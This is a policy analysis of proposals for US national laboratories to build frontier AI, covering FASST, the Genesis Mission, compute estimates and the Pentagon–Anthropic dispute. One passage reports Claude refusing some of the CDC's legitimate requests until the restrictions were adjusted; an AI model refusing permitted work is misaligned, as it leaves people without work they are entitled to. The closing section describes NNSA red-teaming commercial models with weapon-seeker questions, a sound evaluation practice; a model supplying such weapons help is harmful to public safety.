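# The US national laboratories' case for government-built frontier AI, and its critics

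## What the laboratories proposed, and how the proposal changed from 2023 to 2025

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns and funds 17 national laboratories, where scientists work on problems from particle physics to the electricity grid. Contractors run most of the laboratories. The system grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Three of the laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) are still responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that handles weapons and non-proliferation. Since 2023, scientists and managers at the laboratories have argued that the government needs its own advanced artificial intelligence for science, for national security, and to judge private companies' AI independently.

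Individual laboratory staff have made the fullest case for government-built frontier AI. The 17 laboratory directors, who speak jointly through the National Laboratory Directors' Council, have claimed much less, and DOE has changed its account from year to year.

The proposals all start from what the laboratories already have. Turk (2023), in *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk*, told a Senate committee that DOE had four of the world's ten fastest openly benchmarked supercomputers, 34 facilities with instruments open to outside researchers, and a laboratory workforce of over 70,000. The fastest machine, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first American exascale computer, meaning it could perform at least a billion billion high-precision calculations a second. Two more were on the way, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago and Lawrence Livermore in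 California. Scientists have mostly used such computers for simulation. They write down the equations that govern a fusion plasma, for example, and the machine calculates how the plasma will behave.

An AI model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the function's output fits a body of data. A language model is trained on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to predict the next one. A foundation model is trained on broad data, and developers can then adapt it to many tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was in 2023. A foundation model for science is trained on scientific data, such as molecular structures or simulation output, and adapts to many tasks within a field. It is often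 far smaller than a frontier model.

### Five reasons for DOE to lead

Rick Stevens, who directs computing, environment and life sciences research at Argonne, gave the argument its most compact form. Stevens, in *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, a set of slides from May 2024, listed five reasons why DOE needs to lead in AI:

1. DOE's mission requires the best scientific tools, and AI is becoming one.
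2. Private companies' efforts alone will not meet DOE's scientific and national security requirements.
3. Regulating AI will take expertise that is independent of the industry under regulation, and DOE can provide it as a "trusted neutral party".
4. Powerful AI in the hands of bad actors is a new kind of asymmetric threat, and managing it will need new ideas.
5. DOE has the technical ability to lead and to help other agencies use AI, and no other agency is as well placed.

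Some of these arguments bear more directly than others on whether the government should build its own models. Needing the best tools is a reason to have them, but not necessarily to build them, since laboratories usually buy equipment such as microscopes. The threat from bad actors arises because powerful models are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm: a model that helps chemists design medicines may also help someone design toxins. That is a reason for somebody in government to study such models closely, which may or may not involve training them. The case for building therefore rests mostly on the claims that companies will not supply what DOE needs and that regulators need expertise from outside the industry.

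The list rests on a causal chain, most of which Stevens drew as a diagram. DOE's computers use scientific data and ordinary text to train foundation models, which staff then adapt to jobs such as running experiments automatically or designing a material to order. The adapted models are supposed to lead to discoveries and better security. Competent oversight is also supposed to follow, on the assumption that people who have built powerful models are the ones equipped to judge other people's.

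Any link could fail while the others hold, so the next three sections examine them in turn. The first covers whether science needs models that the government trains itself. The second covers whether the government needs its own models for security work and for independent evaluation, which is testing by a body that neither built the model nor profits from it. The third covers whether DOE is the right agency to lead, given the cost and the danger of mission creep, the gradual growth of an institution's work beyond its original purpose.

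### 2023: a successor to the exascale project

Laboratory staff had been assembling the argument for some years before Stevens condensed it. *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (Carter, Feddema and colleagues, 2023) set it out in some 200 pages, drawing on workshops in 2019 and 2022 that well over a thousand researchers attended. Six managers from six laboratories, including Stevens, made up the organizing committee. In 2019, the state of the art had suggested that DOE could gain a lot just by letting research teams adopt AI piecemeal. Because of large language models, the committee thought by 2023 that piecemeal adoption would leave the country a follower, and it wanted one coordinated initiative across the department.

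The report describes six lines of work. One is surrogate models, which learn from the output of a slow simulation and then imitate it quickly. Carter and colleagues cited one for fusion plasmas that ran more than 5,000 times faster than the original code. Another is foundation models for science. In the nuclear weapons program, for instance, staff spend months searching design, manufacturing and test documents for the cause of a faulty component. A language model adapted to weapons engineering might do much of that searching. The other four are inferring the properties of materials and designing new ones, controlling complex systems such as reactors and accelerators, robotic laboratories, and software engineering.

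The committee acknowledged that, although DOE had invented and led the methods of scientific simulation for 50 years, companies were leading many of the main trends in AI and the department would have to work in step with them. But it objected that companies follow markets, that their data look quite different from scientific data, and that their aims only partly match DOE's. It still thought the government was ahead in computing. Carter and colleagues estimated that by late 2023 Frontier and Argonne's new machine, Aurora, would together provide nearly five times the capacity of the system OpenAI had used. That estimate compared two national machines with one company's system at one moment, and a company with enough money could erase the advantage by ordering more hardware.

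The Exascale Computing Project, a $1.8 billion effort to produce new supercomputers and their software, was about to end when the laboratories proposed their AI plan. Taylor (2023), in *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress*, described the plan as designed in part to follow that project, and reported a federal advisory committee's warning that uncertainty about what came next was causing "much anxiety" among project staff, many of whom might leave for private companies. Stevens told senators at a briefing that the new initiative could be several times the size of the old one, though DOE had taken no official position at that point. He also told them that DOE "is probably not the right organization to be the lead on monitoring and regulation." His offer the following year of a "trusted neutral party" is compatible with that statement, because the role was to advise a regulator,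 not to be one, but people who summarize the laboratories' case often miss the distinction.

On September 7, 2023, Stevens and Deputy Secretary Turk appeared before the Senate's energy committee. In *Testimony of Rick Stevens*, Stevens (2023) said researchers should use commercial systems like GPT-4 wherever those are the best tool and their open nature is no problem, but he named three needs they would not meet. First, he said commercial models would never learn deeply from DOE's data, which he described as thousands of times larger than what the largest models had been trained on. Second, work such as operating a reactor requires models whose training data is known and whose output scientists can check. Third, classified or sensitive work requires the most powerful models inside secure enclaves. He asked for an effort similar in scale and investment to the Manhattan Project, with the laboratories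 as "a primary developer" of models for science and security. He also wanted research on AI safety and automated methods, which DOE could give to regulators, for assessing the risks of other developers' models.

Turk, speaking for the department, used some of the same language. His sentence about the mission requiring "the best and most powerful scientific tools" is almost identical to the first reason Stevens gave eight months later, and his remark that private efforts alone would not suffice closely resembles the second. But his emphasis was different. He argued that companies cannot know all the relevant threats, because much of that information is secret, and that they invest where customers are. He concluded that an "unprecedented industry-government partnership" was needed. He said the government would have to develop classified models and DOE would help test advanced systems for dangerous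 abilities, but he did not ask for a new Manhattan Project. He noted that DOE already had work to build on.

### 2024: FASST, and what the directors did not claim

The Department of Energy took up the plan under the name Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, or FASST, and published a roadmap in July 2024. The department aimed to build the "world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" with academic and industrial partners, according to *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Utility Dive reported that a bill then before Congress would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years.

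Stevens described FASST's four pillars in his slides two months before the roadmap came out. Under the data pillar, DOE would clean hundreds of petabytes of scientific data and convert it into a form that can train a model. Under the computing pillar, it would buy new machines for training and running AI, separate from those that serve general science. The plan for the models pillar was to build about a dozen new foundation models a year, each for a particular field, and the plan for the applications pillar was to adapt them to hundreds or thousands of uses within DOE.

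The plan used the word "frontier" loosely. Stevens wrote of training about ten "Frontier" foundation models a year, but nearly all of his 11 examples were specialists, including models for materials and chemistry, particle physics, the smart grid, and carbon dioxide management. Only a "knowledge integration" model, which would read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and coordinate the other ten, comes close to what companies mean by a frontier model. Specialist models and a general frontier model differ greatly in cost and in how directly they compete with industry, so an argument for a good battery chemistry model is not an argument for a government rival to GPT-4. Stevens also advised starting on applications immediately with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt, and replacing them as better ones appeared. Under his plan, then, some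 of the benefits could come before the government trained any models.

In the same month as the roadmap, the National Laboratory Directors Council published a joint statement, *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in a Competitive Future* (2024). It gives two short paragraphs to AI, one of its seven areas of innovation, which also include quantum information, fusion and microelectronics. The directors wrote that AI "can significantly accelerate the pace of scientific discovery itself", and that DOE's research system can develop "trustworthy, secure, and energy-efficient AI systems" by building on the laboratories' computers, their scientific and classified data, and their long partnerships with industry. In a separate box on dual-use science, they noted concerns that AI tools for designing drugs and biological materials could be used to cause harm, and called for work on AI safety and security.

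In their two paragraphs on AI, the directors did not mention FASST or frontier models. They also did not argue that private companies will fall short, that regulators need DOE as a neutral party, or that no other agency could do the job. Stevens and colleagues who share his view make those claims, and it is a mistake to cite them as the collective position of the 17 laboratories.

### 2025: the Genesis Mission

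President Trump replaced FASST with the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. The White House's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) requires the Secretary of Energy to set up an "American Science and Security Platform". This shared platform is to connect the laboratories' supercomputers and commercial cloud computing to federal scientific data, foundation models for particular fields, AI agents that can run parts of a research project, and robotic laboratories. The order gave DOE 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to list the available computers, including those of industry partners, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge.

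The order gives companies a larger role than the earlier plans did. The Secretary must write standard agreements for sharing data and models with outside partners, decide who owns and may sell the results, and vet everyone who gets access. The section headed "Evaluation and Reporting" requires an annual report on the program's own progress, and the order has no provision for testing private companies' models.

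| | Laboratory staff, 2023 | FASST, 2024 | Genesis order, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the models | The laboratories, as "a primary developer" | DOE and its 17 laboratories, with partners | DOE runs the platform; nothing reserves the training of models to the laboratories |
| Role of industry | Source of methods, hardware and everyday AI tools; its aims match DOE's only in part | Collaborator | Partner that brings computing, data and models under standard contracts |
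| Safety and evaluation | AI safety research; methods for assessing companies' models, for regulators to use | Insight into how large AI systems behave; safety, security, trustworthiness, privacy | Cybersecurity, vetting of users, export controls |
| Stated goal | Undisputed US leadership in AI for science, energy and security | The most powerful scientific AI systems in the world | Faster discovery, stronger security, "energy dominance" |

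The goal most often attached to Genesis is to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade." It is not in the order; McKenzie (2025), reporting for the American Institute of Physics, traced it to a DOE press release. The target covers science as a whole, and DOE could in principle meet it without training a large model. The department's slogans shifted similarly, from the world's most powerful AI systems under FASST to "the world's most powerful scientific platform" in DOE's *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

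### What the election changed and what industry changed

The change of president plainly explains some of this, but not all of it. Clean energy and climate run through the 2023 and 2024 documents, while the Genesis order's priority fields are manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors. Genesis's silence on testing companies' models also looks like a policy choice. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Stevens quoted in his slides, had directed DOE to develop tools for detecting whether AI models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Industry's progress since then can hardly explain the omission, since stronger private models make outside testing more useful.

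The work did survive elsewhere in the department. By November 2026 DOE had replaced its old FASST web page with the Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?*, where it still lists adversarial testing of models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. (The title reflects a presidential order of September 2026 that, as Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports, has agencies write "superintelligence" wherever they used to write "AI". It does not mean that DOE claims to have built one.)

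The retreat on computing began earlier, under the administration that launched FASST. *AI for Science, Energy and Security* (Stevens, Carter and colleagues, October 2023) included in a list of DOE's unique strengths that it "operates the most capable computing systems". Stevens reused the list with slight changes in slides from May 2024, which claimed only the most capable *scientific* computing systems. The same slides describe the United States as the clear leader in commercial AI and government as underinvesting, and put the need at ten times DOE's existing exascale capacity for AI. A year earlier, staff had been counting on a fivefold lead over OpenAI. No election took place between these documents, so the growth of the industry is a much more likely cause of the retreat than a change of administration.

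The move from building the best systems to hosting a shared platform is harder to attribute to one cause. An administration friendly to business would favor it, but so would any administration that had looked at what the companies were spending. According to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), partners had pledged or provided $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing by November 2026, which suggests that much of the platform would depend on them. The department has even reversed the old claim to be uniquely well placed. Its list of Genesis challenges describes work on a scale that no single laboratory, university, company or federal agency could manage alone.

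The laboratories still have a role in building models. Zhang (2025) reported that one of the first Genesis awards went to Argonne, for a consortium that will build and deploy AI models across several scientific fields. At least one laboratory, Los Alamos National Laboratory, also wants to build frontier models itself. An undated fact sheet from its government affairs office, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, asks for sustained investment so that the laboratory can use its experimental data, including results from weapons tests, to build "frontier-class AI models for defense and research".

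## Does science need models that the government trains itself?

Los Alamos wants to build its own models because it holds data that nobody else has. Stevens and his colleagues apply the same reasoning to science as a whole. They argue that scientific data differ from the text on the web and that companies will not train models on them. The Department of Energy has the data, along with the computers and scientists to use them, so they conclude that it must train the models itself.

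The claim about data has the best support. Stevens wanted DOE to prepare 1,000 trillion tokens over five years. By his figures, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 were each trained on about 15 trillion. Much of DOE's data would be measurements and simulation output. His sketch gave 100 trillion tokens each to accelerators, cosmology, fusion, reactors and manufacturing, and only 3 trillion to computer science. A language model cannot process detector signals the way it processes prose. Thakur (2025) reports in *AuroraGPT* that Argonne staff have been rewriting scientific records as "narratives" because they have not worked out how to turn the raw data directly into tokens.

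Holding the data gives DOE only a limited advantage, because the data is hard to prepare. The National Academies' expert committee report, *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), describes data sets that DOE's scientists built ad hoc, in formats too varied to process quickly in bulk. Stevens also warned that slow data preparation would hold back the whole program.

The claim about companies is weaker. "We talked to them — they're interested in it; they can't afford to do it," Stevens told a DOE advisory committee, as FYI's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) reported. If money was the obstacle, DOE could have paid a company. It is also hard to believe that money is the obstacle now, when *HPC In An AI World* (February 2026), by the computer scientist Dan Reed, writing as hpcdan, put AI investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The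 remaining claim is that companies see no profit in the work, and that depends on the field. Stevens's own slides included MatterGen, a Microsoft model that designs materials, and the National Academies cite a Microsoft weather model that outperforms traditional forecasting at lower cost. Companies train on scientific data where the data are public and the uses attractive, but there is much less reason to expect them to build a model for tuning particle accelerators.

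### What Stevens asked for

Stevens told his advisory committee that, by his estimate, each of his 11 example models would need about 100 people to develop and evaluate, and the whole initiative would need about 2,000 more staff. He said some 200,000 researchers might use the models every day. Building them could "completely consume" both exascale computers run by DOE's Office of Science, Frontier and Aurora, so other research would need new machines.

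In his slides, he wanted those machines to provide 200 "AI exaflops" for training within a few years, and another 200 for running the finished models. An AI exaflop is a billion billion operations a second at the low precision that suffices for AI. The schedule started with three models in fiscal year 2026 and reached 12 in 2030, with 1,000 AI exaflops by then.

### Four degrees of control

Training a model is the most expensive of several ways to get the use of one. DOE can choose among four degrees of control:

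- Buying access. Scientists send their questions to a company's computers and get answers back. The company can change or withdraw the model at any time.
- Hosting. The company installs its model on government computers. The data stay inside, but the company usually keeps the parameters and training data secret.
- Adapting an open-weight model. Laboratory staff train the model further on their own data. They can keep their copy forever, though they may not know what went into the original.
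- Training from scratch. DOE chooses the data and the design, and pays for all of it.

The unusual nature of scientific data is a reason to adapt an existing model if scientists can express the data as text. If they cannot, as with pressure and temperature fields in a plasma, a language model may be a poor starting point, and it makes sense to train a model from scratch. Such a model can be small. Microsoft's weather model has 1.3 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion.

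Companies' lack of interest is a reason for somebody else to do or fund the work, at any of the four degrees. DOE's assets show that it could train models, but not that it must, since it can also release data for others to use. It contributed the data for one model in Stevens's slides, MACE-MP-0, which predicts how atoms interact in materials as varied as battery cathodes and ice. A university-led group trained the model on the Materials Project, a public database run from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

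So the argument supports many small scientific models, some of them trained from scratch, but not a large general-purpose model.

### Lockwood's objections

After hearing Stevens speak in Hamburg in May 2024, Glenn Lockwood (2024) complained in *ISC’24 recap* that Stevens never said what a foundation model for science would do that other foundation models could not. He also asked who would make better use of a billion federal dollars, the companies behind GPT-4 and Claude or government scientists starting from scratch. Lockwood had left a DOE laboratory for the AI industry and was working on AI supercomputers at Microsoft, which had an interest in the answer.

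Later, when DOE invited comments on its FASST initiative, Lockwood accused the department's experts of conflating two kinds of model. In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, Lockwood wrote that they would call for trillion-parameter models on one slide, then cite papers about models with a few billion parameters, which take a couple of hours to train. The criticism fits Stevens's slides, which put GPT-4's estimated 1.8 trillion parameters alongside specialist models like MatterGen.

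Lockwood argued that training a language model on a field's literature helps it against others of the same size, but that a larger general model still does better. Thakur's slides offer some support, since a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored highest on 4,425 multiple-choice astronomy questions. However, another AI model wrote the questions, and multiple choice is a better test of recall than of research. Lockwood's argument does not apply to models of weather or plasma, which are not language models, and he does not object to those. He suggested using companies' frontier models to generate training data for small scientific models, which DOE could then train on its own computers.

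Lockwood also doubted that the government could keep up. DOE requested proposals for Frontier in 2018, and the machine entered the world rankings in June 2022. He contrasted this with xAI and Nvidia, which went from the first rack of an exascale machine to its first job in under three weeks. That comparison is unfair because it leaves out the time xAI spent on design, ordering and the building. His other comparison is better. Oak Ridge took four years to go from hundreds of petaflops to an exaflop, an increase of roughly fivefold or more, while Microsoft took less than two.

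In a set of notes, Lockwood advised the government to "give up" on retaining staff and plan for constant turnover. The National Academies are more hopeful that interesting problems and long careers can attract staff, but they agree that lower salaries and slow funding make it hard for DOE to compete. This is a serious problem for a plan that calls for 2,000 new people.

### How long would a frontier model take?

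Lockwood estimated that training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024, would occupy all of Frontier for three to six months. Anyone can check this with a rule of thumb that Stevens also used: training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition that produce the model's prediction, and the other four go into working out how to adjust the parameter. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens,

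6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, gives the same figure.

Frontier has 9,408 nodes with four graphics processors each, according to Abraham's *Frontier Architecture Overview* (2024). Their manufacturer, AMD (2022), lists a peak of 383 trillion operations a second for each processor at 16-bit precision, which is precise enough for training. The whole machine therefore has a peak of 1.44 × 10^19 operations a second. No training run reaches the peak, because processors spend time waiting for data from one another. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) reports 36% of peak for a model with 175 billion parameters and 32% for one with a trillion, so 30% is a reasonable assumption. At that rate the run would take about 100 days. However, the trillion-parameter test lasted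 only ten training steps, and a run of several months would also lose time to hardware failures. Given the estimate and these caveats, Lockwood's range looks right.

The National Academies estimated that Aurora would need about 200 days to train a model like GPT-4, and concluded that DOE should not compete directly in general-purpose models. But they seem to have used the wrong speed for Aurora. At its rating of 1.01 exaflops, 200 days comes to 1.7 × 10^25 operations, close to outside estimates of what GPT-4 took. That rating is for the high-precision arithmetic that simulations use, while AI models are usually trained at lower precision. *AERIS* (2025), a paper on an Earth-system model that Argonne trained on Aurora, gives specifications that imply a 16-bit peak nearly 30 times higher. If Aurora could sustain 30% of that peak, it would train a model like GPT-4 in under a month.

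The Academies' conclusion still holds, because the largest training runs have grown. In mid-2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 13 times Llama's total. Newer models may well have taken more, but companies have largely stopped publishing such numbers. The table assumes 30% of peak performance throughout. For Solstice, a machine planned for Argonne, it also assumes that each chip matches Nvidia's B200.

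| Machine | Peak at 16-bit precision (operations a second) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Grok 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 1.4 × 10^19 | 100 days | 3.7 years |
| Aurora | 2.9 × 10^19 | 50 days | 1.8 years |
| Solstice, due in 2027 | 2.3 × 10^20 | 1 week | 3 months |

Solstice will expand what DOE can train more than Lockwood could have foreseen. In *Agentic AI & Science*, Foster (2026) told a meeting of research computing staff that Solstice will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that a 10,000-chip machine called Equinox will come first. Both come from a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. With Solstice, DOE could train a model on the scale of Grok 4, two years after xAI did. But Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. If that continued, a frontier training run in mid-2027 would need 25 times as much computing as Grok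 4's and would occupy Solstice for about six years.

Companies also need computing for experiments and customers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* counts AI chips sold through 2025 as equivalent to 20.2 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI was using 10–15% of the world's operating supply at the end of that year. By those figures, Solstice would have roughly a tenth of the computing power OpenAI already had.

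Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from Epoch AI's database that put the cost of one frontier training run at hundreds of millions of dollars. The government could afford one run, but repeating it every year, with the staff and experiments that each new model requires, would be harder. The Academies note that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have cut training costs about tenfold. More efficient methods make DOE's machines more useful, but they help the government less than they would if companies couldn't adopt them too.

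### What the laboratories' own models achieved

The laboratories' main attempt at a general scientific language model is AuroraGPT, which Stevens leads at Argonne. When training began, TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* described a model with a trillion parameters. Argonne's *AuroraGPT* outlines planned models of 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more, and reports one finished model, trained on 2 trillion tokens. That model has 7 billion parameters. Argonne's list of the project's results includes a cut in preprocessing time from an hour to two minutes, but no scientific task on which AuroraGPT beats a company's model.

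The main obstacles were that Aurora was late and hard to keep stable, its Intel processors needed their own software, and the money came from Argonne's internal research fund. A shortage of raw computing power does not explain the gap. By the six-operations rule, training AuroraGPT's 7-billion-parameter model took about 8 × 10^22 operations, which all of Aurora could perform in under three hours at 30% of peak. AuroraGPT was a pilot, and it would be wrong to judge FASST's much larger plan by it. But it is the best available evidence of what the laboratories can do with language models, and it does not suggest that they were close behind the companies.

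Intel's engineers later got further on the same machine. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens. It scored 47% on a standard test of academic knowledge where guessing earns 25%, slightly below the open model whose recipe it followed. They also started training a 220-billion-parameter model but stopped at 100 billion tokens, under 1% of Llama's total, because they were testing the software. The training ran at around 90% of ideal efficiency on about a tenth of Aurora. Aurora can therefore train large language models, though nobody has yet used it to produce a competitive general model.

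Specialist models suit the laboratories better than general-purpose ones. *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024) describes small materials-science language models trained on Oak Ridge's Frontier, and Argonne has built AERIS. DOE has chosen this route under the Genesis Mission. Foster listed 16 model teams, none of which is building a rival to GPT. They work on subjects such as fusion, the power grid, critical minerals and light sources.

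Laboratory scientists mostly get their general-purpose models from companies. In February 2025 about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories spent a day testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own research problems. A Brookhaven physicist credited OpenAI's o3-mini-high with deriving a previously unsolved equation, despite quite a few errors along the way. Thakur reported that by September 2025 Argonne was offering its researchers about 30 models on its own computers. Four were versions of AuroraGPT, and most of the rest were open-weight models from companies, including OpenAI, Meta and China's Alibaba.

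### Companies' models and scientific discovery

Companies have also built research tools on their own general-purpose models. The National Academies committee describes AI co-scientist, which Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model. Its agents propose hypotheses, review the literature and plan experiments, while a scientist gives feedback and makes the final decisions. It suggested new ways to slow diseases such as liver fibrosis that the committee thought promising. The committee warned, however, that such models can just as easily produce plausible but wrong answers.

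Argonne researchers have used a company's model in a similar way. Foster described their system for designing antimicrobial peptides, short molecules that kill bacteria and other pathogens. In the prototype, they gave ChatGPT abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and had it suggest which organism a peptide acts on. Other agents predict the peptides' structures, and the system is designed to link these agents to supercomputers and automated laboratories for testing.

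Neither project needed a general-purpose model trained by the government, which weakens the case for DOE building one for science. The projects are weaker evidence against specialist models, because both could draw on a large published literature that a language model can read. If the data for a fusion experiment are in an Argonne or Princeton archive in a format that only a few people understand, a better language model will not help much until somebody puts them into a usable form.

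### Secrecy, reproducibility and Chinese models

Defenders of government-built models reply that access to a company's service is not enough. Scientists cannot send classified data to an outside company's ordinary servers. That is a good objection to buying access, but hosting a company's model inside a secure facility deals with it, and so does adapting an open-weight model. (Whether the government should depend on a supplier for weapons work is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

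Reproducibility is a harder problem. A scientist who publishes a result from a company's model may be unable to repeat it a year later because the company has replaced the model. Nobody outside the company can check whether the answer was already in the training data. *DOE Should Develop AI-Based Foundation Models Fused With Traditional Computational Methods*, the National Academies' press release for their DOE-sponsored study, says the department should enforce standards for documenting and reproducing scientific models. The study committee also backed building models in-house, arguing that private interests will not meet the government's scientific needs.

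Open weights solve part of the problem, since anyone can keep a copy and run it again. But Duraisamy wrote in *Some insights from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18* that participants at a Genesis meeting in February 2026 worried that all of the top-performing open-weight models were Chinese. He added that reproducibility would become "structurally impossible" if American science had to rely on closed models instead. That is too strong, because a laboratory can archive a Chinese model and run it without sending any data to China. The laboratory still would not know what the developer trained the model on, and it could not count on the next version being open.

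This is the best scientific argument for a large American model with public weights and public training data, but it doesn't show that DOE has to train the model. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, had already published the data, training recipe and intermediate versions of the model that Intel's engineers copied on Aurora. DOE could fund more work of that kind or lend a supercomputer for it. Stevens may now care less about who trains the underlying model. At the February meeting, he told Duraisamy that Genesis should be "Openclaw for Science", a reference to an open-source AI agent that can run on models from many developers.

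## Does the government need its own models for security and independent evaluation?

The case for government-built AI ought to be stronger in security work than in other research. Scientists who lose access to one company's model can usually switch to another, but switching is harder for weapons designers because any replacement has to run on classified computers. The security case rests on three claims that people tend to make together: that the state must not depend on a supplier it cannot control, that only people who build advanced models can judge them, and that the laboratories would be neutral judges.

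### Dependence on a supplier

The fullest argument against relying on private AI companies comes from outside the laboratories. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in September 2024, Sitaraman and Pascal argued that the government should own and run data centers and models alongside the private ones. They pointed to Elon Musk, who had withheld service from his Starlink satellite network to stop a Ukrainian attack. They thought an AI contractor might also withhold service if its leaders disagreed with government policy, and that a sole supplier could charge what it liked. They welcomed FASST but thought it too small and too reliant on private infrastructure.

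In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood asked when a major technology firm had ever withheld products from the government over policy. He meant the question sincerely, but said he couldn't picture a successful company doing so, since companies outlast presidencies. He added that government computing also gets interrupted, such as when Congress fails to pass a budget.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested both predictions in 2026. The facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under contracts that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its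 other restrictions but kept those two, and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it preferred.

After Anthropic restricted two uses of its product, President Trump ordered every federal agency on February 27, 2026, to stop using all of the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

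The ban affected the laboratories. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore. NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. A spokesperson said DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*.

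Two courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth's designation broke the procurement law he had cited. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that Hegseth had made under a second law. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the majority's finding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that law or the Constitution. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably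 grant the request.

### What the dispute says about ownership

Sitaraman and Pascal were right that a supplier might hold out against the government on principle, though Lockwood was also right that it would not simply walk away, since Anthropic wanted to keep selling. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the best argument on the government's side, which is that a vendor's power to withhold critical technology or put conditions on it is an operational risk even if the vendor never intends sabotage. A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic had told the department to call in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits, which nobody running a military operation would want to do.

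The technical risk was smaller than the Pentagon first claimed. In a memorandum, it warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not reach a copy running on the department's systems, see what users typed, or shut it down. The limits on use existed only in the contract. A model hosted on government systems therefore gives the government a working copy that the supplier cannot take back. But upgrading Claude means replacing the whole model with a newly trained one, which the supplier can refuse to sell or offer only on new terms.

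Relying on a supplier's model can also interrupt ordinary work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Anthropic's Claude was refusing some of its requests because the agency was using the commercial version with its ordinary safety restrictions. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem. Laboratory staff who study pathogens or nuclear materials could easily run into similar refusals and would have to wait for the company to act.

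A government-trained frontier model would solve all of these problems only if it were good enough to use, and the government had cheaper remedies. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Hegseth also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel a company to supply the government. For the most sensitive work, a laboratory can keep an open-weight model indefinitely.

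Even so, the best model is harder to replace than an adequate one. In February, Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it." By April, according to news reports that the California court cited, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos, Anthropic's new model. Their use of Mythos is good evidence that the government depends on frontier companies, but it is also a reason to doubt that a DOE model would end that dependence. Agencies that went back to a banned supplier for a better model would probably do so again if the DOE model fell behind.

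### How NNSA tests a model for nuclear risk

The laboratories' claim to special knowledge is much stronger for nuclear weapons. NNSA has tested commercial models for nuclear risk since at least April 2024, when its staff began questioning Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment. Anthropic disclosed the work that November.

The company supplies the model, and NNSA's specialists ask it questions that someone trying to build a weapon might ask, then judge whether the answers would help. An outside tester could not judge the answers. Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero (2024) write in *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science*, comments from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, that in the case of biological weapons, non-experts struggle to tell whether a model's instructions are accurate, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. American law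 is even stricter about nuclear weapons. It treats design information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, so even telling a company that an answer was correct could reveal a secret.

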